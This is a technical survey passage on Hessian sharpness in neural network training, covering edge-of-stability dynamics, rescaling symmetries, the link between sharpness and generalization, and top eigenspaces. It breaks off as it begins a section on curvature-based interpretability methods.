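For models with billions of weights, Kalra and colleagues use critical sharpness, 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss. To find η_c, they start from a guess and keep doubling or halving it until one learning rate lowers the loss and twice that rate raises it. They then halve the interval between the two rates about four times. Each trial needs one forward pass, which computes the loss without gradients. Because η_c changes slowly, the previous estimate is usually a good starting guess, and the search takes five or six passes.

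If the loss is close to quadratic along the update, critical sharpness under gradient descent equals κ, the curvature along the step. This curvature is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector, so it can be well below the top eigenvalue. With Adam, the same relation holds approximately for the preconditioned Hessian.

When Kalra and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 with full batches, its sharpness rose gradually from early on, while its critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the edge of stability. With smaller batches, both rose gradually. Critical sharpness can therefore stay nearly flat during progressive sharpening, and a sudden rise in it may come from a change in the gradient's direction rather than in the Hessian.

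Another of their experiments kept the weights fixed and varied the update direction. They took one pre-trained checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B, an openly released language model, and computed updates from different mixtures of mathematical and general web text. For each mixture, they measured how far the weights could move along the update before the loss on various kinds of text increased. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the critical sharpness for general text was about ten times that for the other tasks, and it fell as the share of general text grew. With the same weights and the same test loss, critical sharpness varied greatly depending on which data supplied the update.

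### Rising curvature in OLMo-2 7B

Kalra and colleagues traced the critical sharpness of OLMo-2 over time, using published checkpoints from the whole of training. Pre-training covered 4 trillion tokens of web text. The learning rate warmed up for 2,000 steps, then followed a cosine decay set to reach a tenth of its peak after 5 trillion tokens. Because pre-training stopped at 4 trillion, the rate ended at about 19% of its peak. A second stage, mid-training, used 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected text while the rate fell linearly to zero.

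Critical sharpness dropped quickly early in pre-training, then rose through the rest of pre-training and mid-training. This is the best evidence so far that curvature keeps rising in a large language model trained with an ordinary recipe. But between the end of warmup and the end of pre-training, the falling learning rate alone raised the stability threshold more than fivefold, so the measurements cannot separate sharpening caused by fitting the text from sharpening that the lower rate permitted.

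The absolute values also depend on how Kalra and colleagues reconstructed the updates. The published checkpoints do not include Adam's running averages, so the researchers rebuilt these over 100 steps with the weights held fixed, then averaged critical sharpness over the next 100 steps. Their batches contained about 65,000 tokens, some 60 times fewer than in the original training, and they acknowledge that this changes the edge-of-stability threshold. They also used different text for the two stages, so a difference in critical sharpness between the end of pre-training and the start of mid-training might come from the data. The upward trend within each stage is more reliable than any single value, but it does not show how close the original run was to its own threshold.

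### When the learning rate decays to zero

Many schedules, including OLMo-2's mid-training, lower the learning rate η to zero. As η falls, the threshold 2/η grows without limit, but sharpness cannot keep pace with it indefinitely because the updates shrink too. How much sharpness rises depends on how quickly η falls and how many steps remain.

A simplified calculation for gradient descent shows the size of the effect. Suppose a run sits at the edge of stability with a learning rate of η₀ = 0.01, so its sharpness is 200. Let ordinary training raise sharpness by ηα per step whenever the threshold allows, with α fixed at 100, which is one unit per step at the initial rate. The learning rate then falls in a straight line to zero over N steps. Sharpness keeps up with the threshold until the learning rate reaches

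η* = (2η₀/(αN))^(1/3)

From then on, the threshold rises faster than sharpness can. The remaining steps add 1/η* to the sharpness, so it ends at 3/η*. If η* is larger than η₀, sharpness falls below the threshold immediately and rises by αη₀N/2.

| Steps of decay | Sharpness when it falls behind | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 342 | 513 |
| 10,000 | 737 | 1,105 |

All three runs start at the same sharpness and end at a learning rate of zero, yet their final sharpness differs by more than a factor of four. In a real network, α changes during training and may shrink as the gradients do, which would reduce the differences. The longer runs also have more time to fit the data, so some of their extra sharpness could accompany a real change in the learned function. Dividing the final sharpness by the final threshold cannot separate these effects, because the threshold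 is infinite and the ratio is zero for all three runs.

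## When the same function has different curvature

Two checkpoints may differ in sharpness because they compute different functions, or only because their weights compute the same function in different ways. For example, the function computed by the two-weight network, f(x) = abx, depends only on the product ab, but the network's sharpness at a perfect fit is a² + b².

### Four fits of one function

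With a target of 1, all four pairs of weights below compute f(x) = x. The last two columns apply the 2/η threshold for gradient descent.

| a | b | Sharpness | Stable at learning rate 0.1 | Stable at learning rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16.06 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | No | No |

The four networks give identical outputs on every input, but their sharpness varies by a factor of 50. Each pair of weights comes from the first pair by multiplying one weight by a number and dividing the other by the same number. A change like this, which alters the weights but not the function, is called a rescaling symmetry.

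At a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20, which excludes only the last pair. At 0.5, the threshold is 4, which leaves only the first. Both rates restrict the weights at which training can settle, but neither prevents the network from learning f(x) = x.

### The lowest sharpness a function can have

A higher learning rate can make every pair of weights that computes f(x) = cx unstable. Since a² + b² is never less than 2|ab|, every fit to a target c has a sharpness of at least 2|c|. The network reaches this minimum, the function's sharpness floor, when the two weights have the same size. If the learning rate is above 1/|c|, the threshold is below the floor, so no fit is stable. For a target of 1, this happens at learning rates above 1.

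Measured sharpness is therefore an upper bound on the floor. If a fit has a sharpness of 16.06, the slope of its function is at most 8.03. The third pair in the table has this sharpness, but its slope is only 1. Low sharpness rules out a steep function, but high sharpness is compatible with either a steep function or a gentle one.

The floor also depends on the architecture. A network with a single weight, f(x) = wx, has a curvature of 1 under the same loss, whatever the target. A function's sharpness floor is defined only for a given architecture, loss and set of training inputs.

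### The floor in ReLU networks

Only one function of the form abx fits the two-weight network's example, so the learning rate cannot affect which fitting function gradient descent finds. Larger networks can fit the same examples with many functions that differ between the training points. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) proves that the learning rate restricts which of these functions gradient descent can settle on.

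They study networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and squared error. Such a network computes a chain of straight segments, and its slope changes at points called knots. For any function that fits all the training examples and has no knots exactly at a training input, they show that

sharpness ≥ 1 + 2 Σ |change in slope at the knot| × g(knot)

for every setting of the weights that computes the function. The sum runs over the knots. To find g at a knot, take the training inputs to its right. Let p be their share of all inputs, d their average distance from the knot and m their mean, and compute p²d√(1 + m²). Do the same for the inputs to the left and keep the smaller result. The value of g is largest near the center of the data and zero beyond the outermost training inputs. Since a stable fit has a sharpness of at most 2/η, the sum can be at most 1/η − ½.

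For example, the constant function f(x) = 1 and the V-shaped function f(x) = |x| both fit a training set with inputs −1 and 1 and a target of 1 for each. The V has one knot, at 0, where its slope changes by 2. At this knot, p is ½, d is 1 and m is 1 or −1, so g is about 0.354 and the sharpness is at least 2.41. A network with two hidden neurons can attain this minimum. The constant function has no knots, and its sharpness is at least 1. At a learning rate of 1, the threshold is 2, so gradient descent can settle on the constant function but not on the V, whichever weights compute it.

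Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network from the same starting point at a range of learning rates. The final sharpness matched 2/η, and the learned function was smoother at higher learning rates, especially near the center of the data. They also estimated the sharpness of the flattest weights that compute each learned function. The bound was close to this estimate and, at large learning rates, to the measured sharpness, so sharpness in those runs carried a good deal of information about the function. In another experiment, they tripled the learning rate when training was near a minimum. The loss jumped, and the run ended at a different, smoother function.

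The theorem does not limit slope changes outside the range of the training inputs. At large learning rates, knots often fall exactly on training inputs. The bound then needs a correction, which is small only if the network has few spare neurons relative to the number of examples.

Later work extends these results. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) shows that when the labels are noisy and the network has one input, gradient descent at typical learning rates cannot settle on a function that passes through every training point. In *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023), Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues prove a similar bound for networks with many inputs. They also describe a function that networks with one hidden layer cannot stably approximate at any fixed learning rate, but adding a second hidden layer lets a network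 compute it at a stable minimum.

With many inputs, however, low sharpness guarantees less about the function. The factor p² gives a knot little weight if only a few examples lie on one side of it, and many inputs give a neuron more ways to separate a few examples from the rest. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) calls the result neural shattering. In its experiments with five inputs, higher learning rates led more neurons to activate on only a small part of the data, and the weights of the neurons that remained active grew. A network can stay within the stability limit this way and still fit the underlying pattern badly.

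### Rescaling larger networks

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows how widely the rescaling problem applies. If the input to a ReLU neuron doubles, so does its output. One can therefore multiply all the weights of one layer by a positive number α and divide those of the next layer by α without changing the function.

This divides Hessian entries for two weights in the first of these layers by α², multiplies those for two weights in the second by α², and leaves entries that mix the layers unchanged. At a minimum where the Hessian is not zero, at least one diagonal entry is positive. Making α very small or very large raises this entry without limit, and the top eigenvalue rises with it because it is at least as large as any diagonal entry. Every such minimum therefore has an equivalent with arbitrarily high sharpness that performs exactly as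 well on new data.

Measures that use more of the spectrum have the same problem. In a network with several hidden layers, one can shrink all the layers but one and enlarge that one to keep the function unchanged. Dinh and colleagues show that if the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, this rescaling can push at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen value, which also raises the trace.

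Rescaling can raise sharpness without limit, but it cannot lower it below a minimum that depends on the function. Changing the parameterization can remove this minimum. For example, weight normalization stores a neuron's weights as a length s and a vector v, and uses only the direction of v. Doubling v leaves the function unchanged and divides the curvature with respect to v by 4, so rescaling v can make this part of the curvature arbitrarily small or large.

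One can object that ordinary training would never produce such weights. The learning rate rules out the most extreme cases, just as a rate of 0.1 rules out a = 10 and b = 0.1. Sharpness could still predict performance among the networks people actually train.

### Different sharpness at equal accuracy

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton test this possibility in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. They changed how they trained the networks instead of editing weights by hand. Most experiments used a VGG-11 image classifier without batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-10 until it classified 99% of the training images correctly.

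| Change to training | Sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Higher learning rate and batch size, fixed ratio | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Stronger sharpness penalty, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Does not improve, sometimes falls |
| Adding batch normalization, same learning rate | Stays about the same in most runs | Rises or falls, depending on the learning rate |

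With batches of 100, the results fit the popular view that flatter networks generalize better. With batches of 5,000, raising the learning rate lowered sharpness just as reliably, to roughly 2/η, but accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain point. Some small-batch and large-batch runs had similar sharpness, but the small-batch runs were much more accurate.

The fixed-ratio experiment relies on the known rule that, for small batches, accuracy stays about the same if the learning rate and batch size grow in proportion. At a batch-size-to-learning-rate ratio of 20,000, a learning rate of 0.005 goes with batches of 100, and 0.025 with batches of 500. Runs with the same ratio had similar test accuracy, but the networks trained with the larger learning rate were flatter. A second architecture, a 32-layer ResNet without batch normalization, gave the same result.

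The sharpness penalty came from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that favors weights whose loss stays low under small perturbations. The penalty improved accuracy with small batches, which makes its failure with large ones more informative. Kaur and colleagues also tried dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, in a small network trained on images of clothing. At a learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 100, switching off 70% of the neurons produced a flatter but less accurate network than switching off 10%.

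These experiments answer the objection for accuracy. Standard training methods can change sharpness a great deal without changing accuracy, and they can also change accuracy alone. However, the study covers small image classifiers, estimates sharpness on a subset of the training data and does not test other measures such as the trace.

Two networks with equal accuracy may also compute different functions. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of test images can disagree on as many as 20% of them if their mistakes are on different images. Neither study shows how often ordinary training leads large networks to the same function at different levels of sharpness. Dinh and colleagues kept the function exactly the same by setting the weights by hand, and Kaur and colleagues compared only the accuracies of networks trained in the ordinary way.

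### Correcting sharpness for symmetry

Rescaling changes sharpness without changing the function, so several researchers have proposed measures that rescaling does not affect. One such measure, adaptive sharpness, scales each weight's perturbation by the size of the weight. In the two-weight network, this multiplies each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two corresponding weights. At a perfect fit, every entry then has size c², and the top eigenvalue is 2c². All four pairs in the earlier table have an adaptive sharpness of 2.

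Transformers have a larger family of symmetries. An attention head uses its query and key matrices only through their product, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the function unchanged. This can mix columns as well as rescale them, and adaptive sharpness corrects only for the rescaling. In an attention layer with four matrices of d² weights each, the query–key and value–output products each allow d² independent changes that leave the function the same, so half of the layer's 4d² weights are redundant (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025, *Hide & Seek*).

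Their alternative, geodesic sharpness, treats all weights related by a symmetry as a single point. It makes three changes to the usual measurement:

1. It ignores movement that only exchanges one equivalent setting of the weights for another.
2. It measures the remaining movement with a length that is the same at all equivalent settings.
3. It follows geodesics, the counterpart of straight lines under this new measure of length, and records the largest rise in loss within a given distance.

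One of their length measures makes the calculation easy in the two-weight network. The squared length of a small change (da, db) is (da/a)² + (db/b)². Ignoring the direction that trades a against b, the two weights must grow or shrink by the same factor. After a distance ρ, both can have grown by e^(ρ/√2), and the loss is

½c²(e^(√2ρ) − 1)²

The result depends on c and ρ but not on how the product is split between a and b. A straight-line step, as in adaptive sharpness, multiplies each weight by 1 + ρ/√2 instead. With c = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this gives a loss of 0.0107 rather than 0.0115. At ρ = 1, it gives 1.83 rather than 4.85, so the shape of the path matters for larger perturbations.

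Da Silva and colleagues report that this correction matters in practice. They measured the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between trained models' sharpness and their generalization gap, the difference between training and test performance. For 72 image transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet, the correlation was −0.41 with adaptive sharpness and about −0.7 with geodesic sharpness. For BERT language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 0.06 with adaptive sharpness to as much as 0.38 with geodesic sharpness. Sharper image models had smaller generalization gaps but sharper language models had larger ones, so interpreting a geodesic sharpness value requires knowing which relationship applies.

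*Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another rescaling-invariant measure, argues more generally that invariance is necessary for a useful measure but does not guarantee a link to generalization. Correcting for rescaling can also remove the curvature's dependence on the learned function. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) measures the length of a weight change by how much it changes the outputs on the training sample. If we divide the two-weight network's curvature by the square of this length, the result is 1 at every perfect fit, regardless of the target or how the weights are scaled.

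Correcting for symmetry also does not remove the influence of the training recipe. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* found that, mostly in transformers, adaptive sharpness correlated better with settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. Part of this correlation may come from attention symmetries that adaptive sharpness does not correct for. But the ReLU results suggest that some would remain even after a perfect correction, because a higher learning rate can lead to a smoother function.

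### When the recipe changes the function

The learning rate can affect accuracy as well as smoothness. In *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, Wang and Roberts (2024) found that larger learning rates improved generalization only once they exceeded the stability threshold. The benefit of starting with a large rate lasted even after they lowered it. Since lowering the rate usually lets sharpness rise again, a network can keep the generalization it gained from early instability even when its sharpness no longer reflects that gain.

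Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimizer affects what a network learns and not just how quickly it learns. They trained a small network on three versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another, each with the pixels in a different order. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer whose preconditioner accounts for interactions between weights. Each optimizer started from the same weights and had its own tuned settings. The network trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and its internal activations occupied fewer dimensions. The trained networks therefore computed different functions. Pascanu and colleagues present these small experiments as illustrations, and the results show that such differences can occur but not how common they are.

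Stupariu and Manolache (2026) compared the accuracy and sharpness of networks trained with Muon and Adam in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*. They trained three networks to recognize objects from sets of points in three-dimensional space, tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer. One network, EGNN, is equivariant, meaning its design accounts for rotations and shifts of the object. The table gives mean test accuracy over four runs and the sharpness of one representative checkpoint.

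| Network | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, Muon | Sharpness, Adam | Sharpness, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.9% | 82.1% | 27 | 129 |
| PointNet | 84.5% | 87.2% | 33 | 714 |
| DGCNN | 87.1% | 89.1% | 12 | 136 |

The networks trained with Muon were more accurate in every case, although they were 5 to 22 times sharper. Their activations also tended to spread over more dimensions. In EGNN's final layer, a measure of this spread was about twice as high with Muon as with Adam. Pascanu and colleagues found the opposite with Shampoo, so a better result does not always come with a more compact representation.

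The difference in accuracy means that the two optimizers led to different functions, but it does not explain the difference in sharpness. Muon and Adam limit different measures of curvature, and neither sets a fixed cap on ordinary sharpness. The networks may also divide the computation differently between layers. PointNet's sharpness of 714 could reflect a function with a high minimum sharpness, a sharp implementation of a function with a low minimum, or some of each. The top eigenvalue alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

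## What the sharpest directions say about the data

When the training recipe sets the top eigenvalue, we can infer little from its value about what the network has learned. But in classification networks, the number of unusually large Hessian eigenvalues is linked to the data, and so are their eigenvectors, each of which describes a specific change to the weights. The link is usually more reliable for the top eigenspace, the space spanned by the eigenvectors with the few largest eigenvalues, than for any single eigenvector.

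### Why there are about as many outliers as classes

A network that sorts images into ten classes typically has about ten Hessian eigenvalues well above the rest. Sagun and colleagues observed this in networks with thousands of weights. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, found the same pattern in a VGG11 with 28 million weights, where the bulk of the eigenvalues lay around zero.

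Papyan removed one part of the Hessian at a time to find the source of the outliers. Removing the Gauss–Newton part eliminated the outliers, while removing the residual part shrank the bulk.

For cross-entropy, the form of the Gauss–Newton part explains the number of outliers. Let p be the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and let eⱼ be the list with 1 for class j and 0 elsewhere. The curvature of the loss with respect to the network's raw outputs is

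diag(p) − ppᵀ = Σⱼ pⱼ(p − eⱼ)(p − eⱼ)ᵀ

Here p − eⱼ is the gradient with respect to those outputs if the correct label were j. The chain rule turns it into a gradient with respect to the weights, gⱼ, so the Gauss–Newton part is

G = average over examples of Σⱼ pⱼgⱼgⱼᵀ

We can average the wrong-label gradients over all examples of one class, such as cats, weighting them by probability. If cat images affect the network in similar ways, this average, g, is large compared with the variation around it. It contributes a matrix of the form ggᵀ, which has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the averages for C classes contribute at most C large eigenvalues. Differences between the wrong labels contribute roughly C² smaller ones, and differences between individual examples contribute most of the bulk of G. When Papyan removed the class averages from G, the C outliers disappeared.

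The number of outliers can stay the same while their size changes. A small model in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) illustrates this. It is a linear classifier with two equally common classes. All examples of a class share the same input, and the two inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the classifier assigns probability p to the correct answer for both classes, the Hessian has exactly two nonzero eigenvalues, each equal to p(1 − p). Both shrink as the classifier becomes more confident, but they remain nonzero.

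The outliers also persist at the edge of stability. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) trained three small classifiers with full-batch gradient descent at learning rates high enough to hold sharpness near 2/η. With k classes, the top k eigenvalues remained well above the next k.

However, the number of outliers indicates little about how the network classifies its inputs. When Gur-Ari and colleagues relabeled handwritten digits as even or odd, the number of large eigenvalues dropped from ten to two, although the images still showed ten digits. When they shuffled the ten original labels at random, so that the network could only memorize them, there were still ten large eigenvalues.

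Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Hessian*, got a different result for random labels. They studied the Hessian of one layer at a time and found a gap after the top eigenvalues when they trained on real labels, but not on random ones. They also found the gap before any training, and proved that a version of it exists in large two-layer networks with random weights and inputs, so outliers do not require learning.

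### Opposing signals

The eigenvectors can be more informative than the number of outlier eigenvalues. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) connects the sharpest directions to small groups of training examples that share a strong feature but need opposite responses to it.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded every image's loss at every step. They then selected the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most and sorted them into groups by eye. One pair of groups was planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. Another was cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights. In text, they found sequences in which a colon was followed by either "the" or a line break.

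A step that strengthens the link between sky and "plane" lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second. The two groups' gradients nearly cancel, but their curvatures add up. For example, suppose 1% of examples have a feature of size 100, multiplied by a single weight w. Half of them have target 1 and half have target −1, and the loss is half the squared error. At w = 0, the two halves have gradients of −100 and 100, which average to zero. Each of these examples has a curvature of 100² = 10,000, and they make up 1% of the data, so they add 100 to the curvature of the full training loss.

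This can explain why loss spikes seem to occur without warning. Once the curvature exceeds the stability threshold, w swings back and forth, and the loss rises on one group and then on the other. The groups are small, so the overall loss hardly changes until the swings are large. In the ResNet-18, the losses of the opposing groups alternated this way, and their largest swings coincided with spikes in the overall loss. The images in these groups also had much higher curvature along the top eigenvector of the full Hessian than randomly chosen images.

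Rosenfeld and Risteski also prove that opposing signals can cause progressive sharpening in a two-layer linear network. Training first reduces the network's use of the opposing feature, which lowers sharpness. It then increases a second-layer weight to fit the useful features, which also makes the output more sensitive to the opposing feature. Liu and colleagues studied sharpening along an irrelevant input, which arises in the same way.

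Three further experiments tested parts of this account:

- Rosenfeld and Risteski passed a plain sky-colored image through the ResNet-18 during training. Its predicted class probabilities first settled and then swung from step to step, mainly toward and away from "plane". The size of the network's internal response to the image grew quickly at first and then slowly declined.
- They trained a VGG-11 with batch normalization at a very small learning rate to approximate gradient flow. Its responses to opposing features kept growing, whereas under ordinary gradient descent they began to shrink once the run reached the edge of stability.
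- They modified SGD to take fixed-size steps for weights with large gradients and to give the newest gradient less influence. The new method matched Adam on two ResNets and in the early training of GPT-2.

The second experiment suggests that the learning rate can change how strongly a network relies on features such as sky, not just its sharpness. The third is weaker evidence, because the modified optimizer could have helped for other reasons. All three leave the training set unchanged, so they do not show whether the spikes would disappear without the opposing images.

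The sharp directions also depend on more than the data. Rosenfeld and Risteski found opposing groups across architectures and training settings, but the specific groups and the order in which they appeared varied. They even found them when a small network fitted a smooth curve to evenly spaced points, a dataset with no obvious outliers. A direction can be sharp because the network's features respond strongly to certain inputs, even if those inputs do not look unusual.

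### Does learning happen in the top eigenspace?

Gur-Ari and colleagues found that, early in training, nearly all of the gradient moves into the top eigenspace. They measured this with

‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient and g_top is its component in the space of the top k eigenvectors, with k equal to the number of classes. The ratio rose close to 1 in a fully connected network on handwritten digits and in a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The top eigenspace also changed little over long stretches of training, while the space of the next k eigenvectors kept changing.

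To first order, a small gradient step lowers the loss by η‖g‖². If nearly all of the gradient lies in the top eigenspace, a step that uses only g_top should lower the loss by almost as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen mostly in this tiny subspace, but left the direct test to later work.

Song and colleagues carried out that test on a fully connected network with 5,000 digit images, a convolutional network with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a small Transformer with 1,000 sentences labeled by sentiment. They ran ordinary SGD until, on a running average, the component in the top eigenspace had more than 95% of the gradient's length. They then continued the training in three ways, recomputing the top eigenspace at each step:

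- With the full SGD updates, the loss kept falling.
- With only the part of each update inside the top eigenspace, the loss stopped falling and slowly rose in the long run.
- With only the part outside it, the loss fell as fast as with the full updates.

These runs were still far from a perfect fit at the switch, when the convolutional network classified about 53% of its training images correctly and the Transformer about 69% of its sentences. The top-only updates also failed with cross-entropy loss and in two standard image classifiers.

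Song and colleagues explain this with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9% of its length comes from the sharp direction, x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss and y contributes 0.125, so moving x to zero removes less than a third of the loss. Under SGD, noise from the next minibatch then pushes x away from zero again. Lasting progress comes from the slow decrease in y, even though the gradient keeps pointing almost entirely along x.

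When training switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent below the stability threshold, the gradient quickly left the top eigenspace, and it returned as soon as training switched back. At the edge of stability, full-batch gradients also lie mostly in the top eigenspace, because the weights oscillate along the sharp directions. Updates restricted to that eigenspace failed there too.

Momentum and Adam put less of each update into the top eigenspace. For the Transformer, Song and colleagues compared how the weights moved with the gradient to calculate separate effective learning rates inside and outside this space. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 full-batch steps, with a nominal learning rate of 0.01 for gradient descent and 0.001 for Adam.

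| Optimizer | Effective rate inside the top eigenspace | Effective rate outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.033 | 0.47 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.7 |

Runs with higher rates outside the top eigenspace generally trained faster. The momentum result fits the earlier threshold calculation. The rates fluctuated a lot between steps, so the averages are only a rough guide.

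Later experiments support Song and colleagues. *BSFA* (2025) separately scaled the parts of each update inside and outside the top eigenspace, and found that the outside part had a marked effect on training speed while the inside part had little. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same split when several machines train copies of a network separately and periodically average their weights.

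The top component still matters for stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed it from the start of training, and the loss often diverged early at larger learning rates. Song and colleagues also found that sharpness rose faster without it.

The evidence therefore supports Gur-Ari and colleagues' observation about the gradient but not the idea that learning happens in the top eigenspace. Training can succeed in other low-dimensional spaces. Song and colleagues cite a ResNet8 that other researchers trained in a 15-dimensional space chosen from the path of an earlier run. For interpretability, this means the top eigenspace contains the weight changes that would most affect the loss, but the network is improving largely through other changes.

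### Why single eigenvectors can be misleading

Researchers might hope to assign a meaning to each top eigenvector. In an appendix, *The instabilities of large learning rate training* (Wang and Roberts, 2023) fits a small network to a W-shaped curve, then moves its weights along each of the top six eigenvectors. Moving along the first mainly changed the curve's left edge, moving along the third mainly changed its right edge, and moving along others changed the bends between them.

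This interpretation can fail when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors are equally valid eigenvectors. Software could then return either one eigenvector for each edge of the curve, or one that moves both edges up and another that moves them in opposite directions.

When the eigenvalues are close but not equal, a small change to the Hessian can rotate the eigenvectors a long way. Take a matrix with λ₁ and λ₂ on the diagonal and add ε to both off-diagonal entries. The eigenvectors rotate by an angle θ given by

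tan 2θ = 2ε / (λ₁ − λ₂)

| Original eigenvalues | Off-diagonal change | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 | 1 | 0.6° |
| 200 and 199 | 1 | 32° |

In the second case, the top eigenvalue changes by only 0.3%, from 200 to about 200.6. A change this small could come from a few more training steps or from estimating the Hessian on a different sample of the data.

Training at the edge of stability makes this problem more likely, because it can hold several eigenvalues near 2/η that would otherwise have grown to very different values. So the training recipe can make individual eigenvectors unreliable even if the space they span is stable.

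It is safer to compare whole eigenspaces. If P is the projection onto the top k eigenvectors of one Hessian and v₁, …, v_k are the top k eigenvectors of another, their overlap is

(1/k) Σ ‖Pvᵢ‖²

An overlap of 1 means the spaces are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. For two random k-dimensional spaces in a network with n weights, the expected overlap is k/n, or 0.0001 for ten eigenvectors and 100,000 weights. In the example with eigenvalues 200 and 199, the old and new top eigenvectors have an overlap of only 0.72, but the top two eigenvectors span the same plane before and after the change, so the overlap between the planes is exactly 1.

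If eigenvalues k and k + 1 are nearly equal, the boundary of the top-k eigenspace is as unreliable as a single eigenvector. It is therefore natural to choose k so that the cutoff falls in the gap after the class outliers.

Real networks show the same difference. Gur-Ari and colleagues noticed that individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly inside a top eigenspace that hardly moved. Wang and Roberts found that the first eigenvectors from before and after a period of instability often matched poorly even when the larger eigenspaces agreed.

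### Do top eigenspaces agree across training recipes?

Wang and Roberts tested the effect of the learning rate. They trained a network on 1,000 clothing images from four classes, starting each run from the same weights, and compared the spaces spanned by the top four eigenvectors. Training became unstable at a learning rate of about 0.03. At 0.05, the eigenspace was still close to that of a stable run at 0.01. The similarity declined at higher rates, and beyond 0.20 the runs became extremely dissimilar.

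They interpret this as evidence that large learning rates lead to new solutions, but networks with different eigenspaces can compute the same function. In the two-weight network, the top eigenvector at a perfect fit points along (b, a), so the fits a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5 have top eigenvectors 31° apart even though they compute the same function.

A high overlap can be misleading too. Wu and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random initial weights and found that the top eigenspaces of corresponding layers overlapped far more than expected by chance, though the weights were nearly perpendicular. The overlap persisted when they varied the learning rate and when they used momentum and weight decay.

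They explain this by the average input to each layer. A layer's Hessian is approximately the product of the average curvature with respect to the layer's outputs and the average of xxᵀ, where x is the layer's input. ReLU activations are never negative, so their mean is usually large compared with their variation. Moving along a top eigenvector therefore changes the weights into each output neuron roughly in proportion to the mean input. If the layer has m output neurons, the overlap between the top m eigenvectors in two networks is about the squared cosine of the angle between the networks' mean inputs to that layer.

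Two mean inputs can be similar for trivial reasons. If all their entries are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the cosine between them is about 0.75, which gives an overlap of about 0.56. In the first layer, the mean input is the average training image, so it is identical in both networks. High overlap in a single layer is therefore weak evidence that two networks use the same mechanism. Wu and colleagues found weaker overlap with batch normalization, which removes the nonzero mean.

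These studies examine a small network's full Hessian under different learning rates, and individual layers under a wider range of settings. No one appears to have tested whether the top eigenspaces of the full Hessian agree between networks trained with Adam and SGD. The computation is feasible for fairly large classifiers, since *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) estimates top eigenspaces for networks trained on ImageNet. It also finds that these eigenspaces overlap with the largest weights much more than expected by chance, so a comparison between optimizers would need to account for differences in weight size.

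## Interpretability methods that depend on curvature

Interpretability methods built on curvature use more than the top eigenvalue. One method ranks the directions within a layer from sharp to flat, and others measure how far the weights can move before the network's behavior changes. The cap of 2/η on that eigenvalue therefore does not determine their results, but the training recipe can affect them in other ways.

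### Ranking the components of a layer

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues look for the parts of a language model that reproduce memorized text. Their method uses the curvature of the loss with respect to a whole weight matrix, but the Hessian for a matrix with a million weights has a trillion entries. They therefore use K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which approximates the Hessian with two much smaller matrices.

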